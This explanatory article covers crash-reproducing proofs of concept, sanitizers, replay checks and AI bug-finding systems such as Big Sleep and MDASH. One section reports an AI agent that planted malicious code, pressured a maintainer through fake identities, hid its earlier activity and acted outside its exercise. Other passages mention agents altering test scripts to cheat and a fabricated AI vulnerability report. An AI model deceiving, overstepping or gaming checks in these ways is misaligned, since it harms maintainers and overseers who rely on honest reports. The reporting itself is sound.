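# Reproducible vulnerability reports and crashing inputs as security findings that can be checked by rerunning them

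## What a vulnerability report contains and why evidence matters

A reproducible vulnerability report describes a security flaw in software and includes a file or script that triggers the flaw. The recipient can run it and watch the program fail. Security researchers have exchanged such files for decades. AI systems now produce many of these reports, and the attached file lets the recipient confirm at least part of a finding without relying on the system that made it.

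A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone make the program do what its security rules forbid, such as run a stranger's code or give away another user's data. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sent Mozilla 112 reports about its Firefox browser. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla counted 22 security flaws among them, and the other 90 or so reports concerned crashes and logic errors unrelated to security.

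An exploit is code or data that uses a vulnerability to benefit an attacker. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or script that demonstrates a reported vulnerability when someone runs it, and it need not cause any harm. A crashing input is a PoC that consists only of data that makes a program crash or trigger an error report.

Two kinds of memory error are very common in this field. A buffer overflow happens when a program reads or writes past the end of a buffer, which is a fixed-size block of memory. Writing past the end overwrites whatever the program stores next to the buffer, which can crash the program or, if an attacker chooses the written bytes well, change what it does. A use-after-free happens when a program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it for other uses. By then the block may hold something else, possibly data an attacker put there.

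A crashing input can come from a person, an AI system or fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Fuzzing usually needs a harness (also called a fuzz target), a small program that passes the inputs to the part of the software being tested. Testers generally also compile the software with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program and print a report when it breaks a rule, such as by reading outside a buffer.

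### One bug from discovery to CVE number

In *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, divides the life of a vulnerability into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment. A flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went through these phases in the winter of 2025–26.

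Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE found a buffer overflow in OpenSSL with what the company calls its autonomous analyzer. AISLE gives its own account of the bug in *OpenSSL Stack Overflow*. The faulty function handles encrypted messages in CMS, a format used in secure email. Such a message can carry an initialization vector (IV), a non-secret value that makes the same text encrypt differently each time. OpenSSL set aside 16 bytes for the IV. The function read the IV's length in one pass over the message and copied that many bytes into the buffer in a second pass, without checking that the length was at most 16. A sender could therefore use a longer IV to make OpenSSL write past the end of the buffer. OpenSSL copied the IV before checking any keys, so the sender did not need to know a secret.

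Fort reported the bug to the OpenSSL project on 14 December 2025. A vulnerability report normally names the affected versions, points to the faulty code, and describes how an attacker could reach it and what they would gain. It may also include a PoC. By custom, the reporter keeps the bug confidential until a fix is released. Valsorda (2026), who led the Go programming language's security team for years, writes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that the software's maintainers owe the reporter a prompt answer and public credit in return for insight and confidentiality.

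The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a report describes a real vulnerability, whether it is new, how severe it is and who should act. The OpenSSL project rated this one High, a rating based partly on observation and partly on estimate. AISLE describes the overflow as a reliable way to crash a program, but adds that using it to run an attacker's code would require getting past several protections and would probably take a second vulnerability that leaks the contents of memory. The project's advisory, *OpenSSL Security Advisory (updated text for CVE-2025-15467)* (Mraz, 2026), likewise describes code execution as possible but dependent on the platform.

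A patch is a change to source code meant to remove a vulnerability. The patch for this bug, *Correct handling of AEAD-encrypted CMS with inadmissibly long IV* (Ustinov, 2026), added two lines and deleted three in a commit dated 12 January. OpenSSL now copies at most 16 bytes and rejects the message if the IV is longer.

In the same weeks the bug got a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a catalogue that numbers each publicly known vulnerability so that people can be sure they are talking about the same one. OpenSSL reserved the number on 6 January and published the record on 27 January, together with the advisory. OpenSSL's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026) contains a description, the affected versions, the type of error, a severity rating, links to the patches, and credits for Fort and Ustinov. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since added a score of 8.8 out of 10 and a link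 to a public exploit. A CVE number is weaker evidence than it may look, because here the project that wrote the faulty code also assigned the number and supplied the description.

The description was also incomplete. On 10 February, Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix reported that a second type of CMS message reached the same flaw. Mraz widened the advisory two weeks later but left the list of fixed versions unchanged.

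### A fabricated report and a file that fails

A report can follow this sequence and still be false. On 4 May 2025, the curl project received a report that was entirely false. Curl is a program and library for moving data over networks, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has up to 30 billion installations. The report came through HackerOne, a website where researchers submit findings, often for money; curl then offered up to $10,000 for a critical flaw. The submitter, evilginx (2025), claimed in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* that a malicious web server could corrupt curl's memory by declaring two streams of data dependent on each other.

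The report looked thorough. It included a patch for an existing server program, code for the malicious server, a script to launch the attack, and the expected output from gdb, a debugger used to inspect a program while it runs. The details also agreed with one another. The server code sent long runs of the letter A, which computers store as the hexadecimal number 41, and the submitter described a processor register full of 41s, as a real overwrite might leave it.

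Stenberg (2026) covers the case under the heading "LIES" in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides from October. The function supposedly at fault does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the debugger session and register contents were invented.

Curl's developers found that the patch for the server program did not apply to the program's current versions, according to Ars Technica's *open source project curl is sick of users submitting ai slop vulnerabilities* (2025). When they asked about this, the submitter explained cyclic dependencies, which nobody had asked about, and gave basic instructions for applying a patch, but did not supply a working one. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a conference talk in which Stenberg admitted wasting far too much time on the report.

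In the OpenSSL case, Ustinov (2026), in *Test for handling of AEAD-encrypted CMS with inadmissibly long IV*, added a file to the project's tests in a commit dated 11 January, the day before the patch. The file is eleven lines of text that decode to an encrypted message with a 17-byte IV, one byte more than the buffer holds. When a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, built with a sanitizer for memory errors, tries to decrypt the message, the program stops at the extra byte and prints where the write happened. Without a sanitizer, a single extra byte may do no visible damage. A repaired version rejects the message with an ordinary error, and Ustinov's test passes only if it does. The result does not depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the file, or on what that author believed about it.

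The fabricated report also contained code, so a "proof of concept" section is worth little until someone has run its code. *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, by Stenberg (user name bagder), lists 36 worthless submissions of this kind ("slop" means careless AI output). The title of one submission ends with "PoC + ASan", where ASan stands for AddressSanitizer, a widely used tool for detecting memory errors.

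The subject of a report is no better guide to whether the flaw is real. In May 2026 Joshua Rogers of AISLE reported a real memory error in curl that, like the invented one, involved streams that depend on each other, though in the older protocol HTTP/2. curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026) describes a use-after-free. An application sets up the dependencies, resets its connection object and then closes it, which accesses memory that the reset already freed. That sequence triggers an error in a build with an address sanitizer. The curl team rated the flaw Low and noted that applications hardly ever use the option involved. A maintainer who went by the text alone would have dealt first with the invented flaw, which its submitter rated High.

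### Why trust in AI findings has become a question now

Outright fabrication has since become rarer at curl. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, quoted Stenberg as saying that by April 2026 the slop reports had stopped and a growing number of really good ones were arriving, almost all written with AI help. The work did not shrink, because by May curl was receiving more than one report per day, according to Stenberg as relayed by Willison (2026) in *The pressure*. In the October slides, Stenberg says a single report takes hours to days to assess, and higher-quality reports take longer. The complaint at curl is now that many reports describe a bug correctly but get its importance for security wrong.

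Producing findings costs far less than reviewing them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software and so has an interest in the point. An AI scan of a business application of 1.8 million lines cost $315 in fees and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time for each, reviewing them came to $128,000, not including any fixes. Valsorda argued in June 2026 that the scarce work has shifted from finding possible flaws to telling which are real. Some of the large programmes now do that work before they send anything out. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) described a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

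Vulnerability reports are faster to sort when their evidence can be run. False AI reports had made Mozilla's engineers sceptical, but Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* credits the minimal test cases in Anthropic's reports with letting the security team reproduce each problem quickly. When Anthropic's model flagged a possible use-after-free in Firefox's JavaScript engine, an Anthropic researcher confirmed the bug in a separate virtual machine and two colleagues confirmed it again before the company filed a report. Mozilla later built a system in which the AI model writes and runs test cases itself. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* contrasts this system with earlier experiments, which produced too many false positives to be practical on a large scale.

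These cases all concern mistakes, or people who passed on a chatbot's output unread, but an AI system may also deceive. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running AI agents through hacking exercises. Its *Incident Report* describes how an agent based on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created several fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

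The conditions were unusual because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Still, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, and they found similar results in models from other companies. The incident did not involve a vulnerability report, and AISI cannot yet say how likely such conduct is elsewhere. But the agent directed its deception at a maintainer,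 and maintainers have to judge vulnerability reports.

In a single report, an AI system can claim that a certain input makes the program fail, that the failure is a vulnerability, that it is urgent, and that the attached patch removes it. People can accept some of these claims without trusting the system, but not others.

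## How a crashing input is checked by rerunning it

Anyone with the right files can test a claim that an input makes a program fail by replaying the input, which means running it again in a clean environment to see whether the failure recurs. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a server that does this automatically, to count the bugs that AI agents found in 33 open-source projects. An agent reads a project's source code, writes an input file meant to crash the program, and submits it to the server, which returns a result in about 10 to 30 seconds.

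### The steps of a replay

The tester first specifies the version of the source code, because an input that crashes one version may not crash the next. A report can identify the exact version by its commit, a recorded state of the code with its own identifier. Zhang and colleagues specify one commit for each of their 70 test cases. They also specify the container image, a template for an isolated environment that contains the program and the libraries and tools it needs.

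The tester then compiles the source with a sanitizer and a harness. Each sanitizer detects different errors. Google's *Reproducing OSS-Fuzz issues* is a guide for developers who receive reports from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. The guide offers three sanitizers, and each report lists the one that caught the bug. Some bugs appear only in a 32-bit build or only in a 64-bit build, so a developer who sees no crash may have to try the other build.

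Next the tester starts a new container. The server does this for every submission, with networking disabled and limits on memory and time. Nothing left over from an earlier run can affect the result, and the program cannot fetch anything from outside, so a crash has to come from the program and the submitted file. The server then copies the file into the container and runs the harness on it. Developers who have built an OSS-Fuzz harness can do the same with a single command that specifies the harness and the file.

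The result depends on what the tester counts as a failure. Security researchers call the mechanical test for failure an oracle. The oracle in Zhang and colleagues' server accepts a run that produces a report from AddressSanitizer, MemorySanitizer or UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. It also accepts a segmentation fault, in which the operating system stops a program for touching memory it may not use, and an abort, in which the program stops itself. It rejects a run that only exceeds the time limit, one that the system kills, and one that only leaks memory by failing to release it after use. OSS-Fuzz, by contrast, treats very slow runs and excessive memory use as bugs, and Google gives separate settings for replaying them.

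The agent also receives a running count of distinct crashes. The server identifies a crash by the sanitizer, the type of error and the top three entries of the stack trace, which is the list of function calls in progress when the program stopped. If the count does not go up, the agent has probably hit the same bug again.

The tester then repeats the run. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a separate program replays every saved file after the agent has finished, and only files that crash the software again count. DARPA, the US defence research agency, applied a similar rule in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between autonomous bug-finding systems. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that an input that did not reproduce its crash lowered a team's accuracy, which could reduce its score.

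If a fixed version exists, the tester runs the same input on that version too. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, accepts an input only if it causes a sanitizer crash before the patch and none after it. Without the second run, an input that triggers a different bug could be mistaken for a reproduction of the known one. Zhang and colleagues did not need this step because they counted any crash in the original code.

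Inputs that once worked do not always pass both runs. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) reran the inputs for past OSS-Fuzz bugs on the vulnerable commit and the fixed one. They dropped about 15% of the candidates at this stage, for example because they could not find the vulnerable commit or because the input did not behave as expected. Some of the bugs dated from systems as old as Ubuntu 16.04, on which current AI agents cannot run, so the researchers moved those programs to a newer system and made sure that the inputs still crashed only the vulnerable version.

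### How sanitizers detect errors

A program that reads one byte past the end of a buffer often keeps running with no sign of an error. AddressSanitizer exposes the error by checking every read and write against a record of which memory the program may use. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues call this record shadow memory in *AddressSanitizer*, the 2012 paper that introduced the tool.

The record needs only one shadow byte for each aligned group of 8 bytes. Blocks of memory normally start at an address divisible by 8, so the usable bytes in a group come first, which leaves only nine possibilities, from no usable bytes to all eight. A shadow value of 0 means the program may use all 8 bytes. A value from 1 to 7 means it may use only that many, counting from the start of the group. A negative value means it may use none, and different negative values stand for different reasons, such as that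 the program has already released the memory. Microsoft documents the same encoding for its own compiler.

To find the shadow byte for an address, the program divides the address by 8, rounds down and adds a fixed offset. The compiler inserts this calculation before each memory access, followed by a test. If the shadow value k is 0, the access goes ahead. Otherwise, for an access of 1, 2 or 4 bytes, the program stops with an error report if

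(address mod 8) + size of access > k.

An access to a full 8 bytes needs only the test of whether k is 0.

AddressSanitizer puts a redzone, a strip of memory that the program may not use, on each side of every buffer. Without redzones, an overflow from one buffer into an adjacent one would go unnoticed. In Serebryany and colleagues' example of a 10-byte array, the first 8 bytes fill one group, which gets the shadow value 0. The remaining 2 bytes begin a second group, which gets the value 2. The groups after that belong to the redzone and get negative values. Array indices start at 0, so index 9 is the last valid byte and index 10 is the first invalid one. The table shows what happens when the program reads a single byte.

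| Index read | Position in its group | Shadow value k | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | k is 0 | read goes ahead |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2, not more than 2 | read goes ahead |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3, more than 2 | error report |
| 16 | 0 | negative | 0 + 1 = 1, more than k | error report |

The redzone after this array is 54 bytes long, so a read at any index from 10 to 63 produces a report. A read beyond the redzone may land in another buffer the program is allowed to use, and then AddressSanitizer misses the error. *MallocSan*, a 2026 paper on a different memory checker, describes the same gap in redzone tools generally. It contrasts them with tools that track each pointer's permitted range, which can check an object's bounds reliably.

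To catch use-after-free errors, AddressSanitizer also marks the whole block as forbidden when the program frees it, and keeps the block in quarantine for a while so that the program doesn't immediately reuse the memory. If the program accesses the block through an old pointer during this time, AddressSanitizer detects the error because the block's shadow values are negative.

*AddressSanitizer*, the LLVM compiler project's manual for its version of the tool, shows the report for a five-line program that reserves space for 100 integers, releases it and then reads one of the integers. The report gives the type of error (a use-after-free), the size of the access (a read of 4 bytes) and its place in the source code (line 4). It also shows that the address lies 4 bytes inside a 400-byte block, which the program reserved on line 2 and released on line 3. A developer can check each detail against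 the source code. AddressSanitizer stops the program at the first error because memory corruption can make later reports misleading.

Serebryany and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 73% from these checks, with memory use 3.4 times as high. The LLVM project now puts the typical slowdown at a factor of two. That is acceptable for testing, but the project advises against using the tool in software released to users because it could make that software less secure.

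AddressSanitizer cannot detect when a program reads memory it is allowed to use but has never initialised, and so acts on whatever value was already there. LLVM's *MemorySanitizer* describes a tool that tracks which memory the program has initialised and reports when, for instance, a decision depends on uninitialised data. The tool typically slows a program by a factor of three. All of the program's code, including the libraries, must contain the tool's checks, or it may report errors that do not exist.

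UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer looks for operations whose behavior the rules of C and C++ don't define. LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* gives the example of adding 1 to 2,147,483,647, the largest number an ordinary signed integer can hold. Other examples are shifting a number by more bits than it has and following a null pointer, which points to nothing. By default, the program prints a report for most of these errors and keeps running. A tester who checks only for a crash, without reading the output, could therefore miss the finding.

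### Bugs that fail only some of the time

Most crashing inputs crash the program every time they are run. Google fuzzes the Chromium browser with ClusterFuzz, and most of the bugs ClusterFuzz files are labeled "Reproducible", according to Chromium's *Reproducing Crashes from ClusterFuzz*. Crashes that don't recur on every run often depend on timing. For example, if one thread frees a block of memory while another is still using it, the order of the two events can change from run to run. Serebryany and colleagues state that AddressSanitizer may sometimes detect such a race as a use-after-free, but is not guaranteed to.

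A tester can deal with this by running the input many times. Suppose that the failure appears with probability p in each run and that the runs do not affect one another. The chance that one run shows nothing is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs all show nothing is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one crash is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each run has a 5% chance of showing the crash, 10 runs have a 40% chance of showing it at least once, and 100 runs have a 99.4% chance. At 10 to 30 seconds each, 100 runs take between 17 and 50 minutes. Rarer crashes take many more runs to reproduce. If the chance per run is 0.1%, 100 runs have only a 9.5% chance of showing the crash, and reaching 99% takes about 4,600 runs.

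The formula is less helpful when no run crashes, because the tester usually does not know p, the probability that a given run crashes. The chance of seeing no crash in 100 runs is about 0.6% if the bug crashes 5% of runs, but about 90% if it crashes one run in a thousand. This probability can also differ between machines, since the number of processors and the other work they are doing affect timing. A useful report of an intermittent bug therefore includes how many runs the finder made, how many of them crashed, and on what kind of machine.

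### One input and all inputs

A single crash can settle the matter because of the kind of claim it supports. Let F(x) mean that the program breaks one of its rules when it processes input x. A bug report makes the claim

there is an x such that F(x),

and one example is enough to prove it. The claim that the program has no such bug is

for every x, not F(x).

One example is enough to refute this second claim, but no number of harmless inputs proves it unless they include every possible input.

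Testing every possible input is not feasible for real programs. In the collection by Shi and colleagues, the median crashing input is 523 bytes long. Each byte can take 256 values, so there are 256^523, or about 3 × 10^1259, different files of that length alone. A fuzzer that tried a billion inputs per second for a century would test about 3 × 10^18 of them. A long fuzzing run without a crash is evidence that bugs are hard to find by fuzzing, but it does not prove that none exist.

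People can sometimes prove a claim about all inputs by reasoning about the code. In the OpenSSL case, the file with the 17-byte initialization vector proved that a message could overflow the buffer. Rerunning it on the repaired version shows only that this message no longer does. To conclude that no message can overflow the buffer there, someone has to read the new code and confirm that it never copies more than 16 bytes. A patch is therefore harder to check than the bug it fixes, because it has to hold for every input.

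A crashing input also does not show how many other inputs reach the same flaw. The file in OpenSSL's tests correctly demonstrated the flaw for one type of encrypted message, and it still did after Jan Lübbe found that a second type reached it too.

### The cost of guessing, building and replaying

To find a bug this way, the finder has to guess where one might be, build an input that triggers it, and replay the input. Building the input takes a lot of work, while guessing and replaying take little.

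Zhang and colleagues measured how an AI agent divides its time between forming hypotheses about bugs and testing them. They collected records of 300 runs in which Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash model searched for bugs in OSS-Fuzz projects. The agent formed 9,551 hypotheses, about 32 per run. It spent 7.3% of its time forming them and 73.8% testing them. Testing one hypothesis took 11.1 times as long as forming one. The agent began to test 7,301 hypotheses and abandoned 4,576 of those tests, or 63%, before reaching a conclusion.

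The paper's "verification" covers tracing data through the code, working out whether an input can reach the suspicious place, building the input and running it, so it combines the second and third kinds of effort. The server's response time gives a separate figure for replay, 10 to 30 seconds per file. The exact shares are also uncertain. The researchers had the same model label each step of its own records and counted doubtful steps as verification, so 73.8% is an upper bound and 7.3% a lower one. Other models may divide their time differently. Still, only a very large labelling error could reverse a ratio of about ten to one.

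Older figures for people and fuzzers also suggest that building the input takes most of the time. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate by Mu and colleagues that security experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report, and longer if the report lacks a usable PoC. Five hours is 600 times as long as a 30-second replay. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding by Keller and colleagues that fuzzers take a median of 324 days to reveal vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects. A recipient who starts from nothing also has to compile the program, but this rarely changes the comparison. Zhang, Park and colleagues give build times of between 16 seconds and about eight minutes for the projects in the AI Cyber Challenge.

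The recipient also saves effort because they can replay a 523-byte file and see the crash without reading any of the project's code. The median project in Shi and colleagues' collection has 613,227 lines of code, and the finder may have to understand a good part of them to get an input to the faulty code.

The laborious middle step can also serve as a defence, which is the main subject of Zhang and colleagues' paper. Their tool, RedHerring, adds decoys to a project's source code. A decoy looks like a real vulnerability but sits behind a condition that no input can meet. An agent that investigates the decoy searches for an input that reaches it and never finds one. To be sure it should stop, the agent would have to prove that no such input exists.

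The defender can prove that claim with secret information. In one version, the defender multiplies two large secret primes to get N, then publishes N and a second number, A. The program enters the dangerous-looking code only if the input contains a number x for which x² leaves the remainder A when divided by N, and the defender has chosen A so that no such x exists. For example, if N is 77 and A is 6, someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can look at remainders after division by 7. There, x² would have to leave 6, but squares leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4, so no x can work. The real N has 2,048 bits. The best known way to settle the question from N and A alone is to find the two primes, which is believed to be infeasible for ordinary computers at that size.

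Zhang and colleagues put five decoys into each of their 70 test cases and gave five AI models the same time limit with and without them. The decoys reduced the number of confirmed vulnerabilities by 38.7% to 60.4%, depending on the model. Warning Qwen3.8-Flash that the code might contain decoys weakened the effect, but the number still fell by 37.2% compared with runs that had the same warning and no decoys. The reduction was also smaller when the researchers replaced the hard condition with one that an agent could work out by reading it. They ran each configuration only once, and they tested only open-weight models because Claude and GPT models refused the task. The decoys also enlarged the source code by an average of 13.8%, and they would presumably slow down a defender's agent as much as an attacker's.

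The decoys wasted the agents' time but produced no false findings. In one run on libxml2, a library that reads XML files, Qwen3.8-Flash suspected the code was a decoy but kept returning to it and submitted five inputs for it. None of them caused a crash, so none counted. When a recipient accepts only inputs that crash the program on replay, the finder's wrong guesses mostly waste its own time.

### What a replay relies on

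The trusted base of a check is everything that must be correct for its result to be valid. For a replay, it includes these parts.

| Part | What it has to get right |
|---|---|
| Source code | It is the version that the report is about. |
| Compiler and sanitizer | They translate the code correctly and report only real errors. |
| Harness | It passes the input to the software in a way that a real application could. |
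| Container, operating system and hardware | They do not cause the failure themselves. |
| Oracle | It reads the output correctly and counts the right kinds of failure. |
| Whoever runs the replay | They run these parts and pass on the true result. |

Any part of the setup used to rerun a crashing input can be wrong, which makes the result misleading. A recipient can reduce this risk by replacing parts of the setup. For example, they can switch between GCC and Clang, the two main open-source compilers for C, because both support sanitizers. A second person can also repeat the whole procedure on another machine.

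The check doesn't require trusting the person or AI system that found the bug. The server accepts only the bytes of the input file from the agent. The agent works on a read-only copy of the source code, so it cannot alter the program that the server tests. Its explanation of the crash doesn't affect the result, even if that explanation is mistaken or deliberately misleading.

This holds only if the finder supplies nothing but data. If the finder also writes the harness, changes the build instructions or provides a modified copy of some other program, anyone rerunning the input has to trust those too until someone has examined them. A reader who accepted the debugger output in the fabricated curl report, for example, would have been trusting the submitter. The same problem arises when an AI agent works in the environment where the tests run. Shi and colleagues let their agents build and run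 the software there, and had to add restrictions to stop them from cheating by altering the test script.

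## How AI systems find crashing inputs

AI systems find crashing inputs in two main ways. In one, a language model writes a harness, and a conventional fuzzer runs it on generated inputs until something crashes. In the other, an AI agent works more like a human researcher, reading the code, guessing where a bug might be, building an input to trigger it and running the program on that input. Google has used the first method in OSS-Fuzz and the second in its Big Sleep project.

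### Harnesses written by a language model

Most fuzzers measure coverage, or which lines of the program each input runs. The fuzzer changes an existing input at random and keeps the new version for further changes if it reaches lines that no earlier input reached. It can do this very quickly, but it never tests code that the harness does not call. By late 2024, after eight years, OSS-Fuzz had helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities, but its harnesses still missed hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

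Google divides a developer's work on a harness into five steps:

1. Write a first draft.
2. Fix any errors that stop it from compiling.
3. Run it and fix obvious mistakes.
4. Run it for longer and find the cause of any crash.
5. Fix the vulnerability.

In August 2023 the OSS-Fuzz team gave the first two steps to a language model. The model drafted a harness from a prompt containing a few fixed examples. If the draft did not compile, the model received the compiler's error messages and tried again. A draft that compiles can still crash because of its own mistake, such as passing a function the wrong buffer length. By late 2024 the model also handled the third and fourth steps, so it could run its harness, see what happened and correct it.

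A model without information about how a function works tends to generate made-up details. Google therefore built an index of the projects in OSS-Fuzz and used it to add function definitions, data types, cross-references and existing tests to the prompt.

These changes increased coverage in 272 C and C++ projects, up from 160 in January 2024, by a total of more than 370,000 lines. In one project, coverage went from 77 lines to 5,434. Fuzzing with the new harnesses found 26 new vulnerabilities, all in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. One of them, CVE-2024-9143, was in OpenSSL. Google reported it on 16 September 2024 and thinks it had probably been there for two decades, out of reach of every human-written harness.

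In cJSON, a library that reads JSON data, a human-written harness already tested the faulty function, but only the AI-written harness exposed the bug. Greater coverage therefore does not explain all 26 bugs. The same line of code can be safe under one configuration and unsafe under another, so a second harness for a function may find a bug that the first one missed.

As with any harness that the finder supplies, someone has to read an AI-written one before relying on the crashes it produces.

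OSS-Fuzz has since become a common test for agents that find crashing inputs themselves. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand of the project's repositories and grades the worst crash they produce on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next.

### Big Sleep and the SQLite bug

Big Sleep is a joint project of Google DeepMind and Google Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. It grew out of Naptime, a framework that gave a language model some of a human researcher's tools, such as a code browser and a debugger. Naptime's designers set up each task so that a program could determine unambiguously whether the model had succeeded. This let them run many independent attempts and keep only those that worked.

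In autumn 2024 the team tried Big Sleep on SQLite, a widely used database engine. The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones. They gave the agent a change with its description and asked it to look for related problems the developers might not have fixed. Attackers often exploit variants of bugs that developers have already fixed. A known change also gives a model a more definite starting point than a request to find any bug.

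The successful run used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model and started from a change to how SQLite handles query conditions, which determine the rows a query returns. The agent looked for a possible mistake in how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables, which look like ordinary tables but get their rows from program code. It first ran a modified version of a test that came with the change, but the test stopped with an error because it needed a module that this build of SQLite did not include. The agent then searched the source code for virtual tables that the build did include and chose `generate_series`, which produces a sequence of numbers. A query on that table crashed SQLite.

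The function that failed, `seriesBestIndex`, receives a column number for each condition in the query. Columns count from 0, and SQLite uses −1 for a condition on the row's ID. To find a position in an array, the function subtracts 1 from the column number. A condition on the row ID therefore gives position −2, which lies before the start of the array. Writing there is a stack buffer underflow, the stack being the memory that holds a function's local variables. Once the program had crashed, the agent worked out this cause and wrote a one-line query to trigger it:

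`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

The query asks for the numbers from 1 to 10 and keeps only the row whose ID is 1.

The oracle in this case was an assertion, a check that stops a test build when something the developers rely on is false. This assertion required a position from 0 to 2, and anyone with the test build can confirm that it fails by running the query. Release builds leave the assertion out, so the query has a different effect there. When the researchers tested a release build, the write changed half of a pointer that the function then follows, and they judged that an attacker could probably exploit this. That judgment rests on their own analysis, and they note that the effect varies with the compiler and its settings. SQLite's developers fixed the bug on the day they received the report, before any official release contained it.

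The agent's original idea was vague, and the bug it found differed slightly from the one it was looking for. The query still crashed the program, although the bug had little to do with the change the agent started from.

Fuzzers had missed this bug mainly because of their harnesses. The OSS-Fuzz harness for SQLite did not include `generate_series`, and another harness contained an older version of the function without the bug. The researchers then ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on the same program that Big Sleep had tested. Its starting inputs contained the necessary keywords, but it did not find the bug in 150 hours of processor time. Coverage was a poor guide here, and AFL is badly suited to database queries because most random changes to a query make it invalid. The team thought at the time that a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities as Big Sleep.

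In 2025 Big Sleep found another memory error in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use.

### Proof as a separate stage

In the SQLite run, a single agent made the guess and built the input. Newer systems often divide this work. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents that run on several different models. It processes a codebase in five stages:

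1. Prepare: index the code and work out which parts an attacker could reach.
2. Scan: have auditor agents look for possible bugs.
3. Validate: have other agents argue for and against each candidate.
4. Deduplicate: merge candidates that describe the same bug.
5. Prove: build an input that triggers the bug, and run it.

In the third stage, Microsoft treats a candidate as more credible if the debating agents fail to refute it. That is still a judgement by language models, and different models can share a mistake. Someone outside the system can check the result by running an input from the fifth stage. Debate is useful because it takes less work than building inputs and can discard weak candidates first.

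Microsoft applies the prove stage only where the type of bug allows it, for example with AddressSanitizer for C and C++ programs. Two Windows bugs that MDASH helped to find differ in how hard they are to prove. CVE-2026-33824 is a double free, in which a program releases the same block of memory twice. When the Windows service that sets up encrypted connections copied a record, it copied a pointer to a block of memory but not the block itself, so the original and the copy each released the same block. An attacker needs only two network packets to trigger this, and the timing does not matter. CVE-2026-33827, in the code that handles internet traffic, is a use-after-free that occurs only if another part of the system releases the memory during a short interval. A PoC for that bug may need many runs to trigger it.

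Some inputs must also follow a complicated format to reach the faulty code. Microsoft wrote an extension to the prove stage for CLFS, the Windows component that manages log files. It contains the layout of these files and the order in which Windows checks their parts, so the agents do not have to work these out. Microsoft says that a candidate without an input is in practice just another report awaiting triage.

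Microsoft tested MDASH on a driver it uses in job interviews, in which it had planted 21 vulnerabilities. The company had never published the driver, so the code could not have been in the models' training data. MDASH found all 21 vulnerabilities with no false positives. On old versions of two Windows components, it found 96% of 28 past vulnerabilities in CLFS and all seven in the internet code. Microsoft ran these tests on its own product, with few cases, and warns that the results do not predict how many future bugs MDASH will find.

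OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a similar pipeline, with separate stages for finding bugs, validating them, assessing whether an attacker could exploit them, and writing patches. In one run on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the pipeline validated 948 vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user gain greater privileges. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 per vulnerability.

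### Building proofs for bugs that other AI systems report

If proof is a separate stage, one system can build it for another system's findings. Linux developers email proposed changes to public lists, and AI reviewers now comment on many of them. Google's reviewer, Sashiko, describes suspected bugs in words but supplies nothing to run. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* that only 21.2% of Sashiko's emails get a reply. They also cite an evaluation of 48 AI review threads in which 16 reviews were incorrect. Their system, ReproCue, takes such a review and tries to build a PoC for the reported bug.

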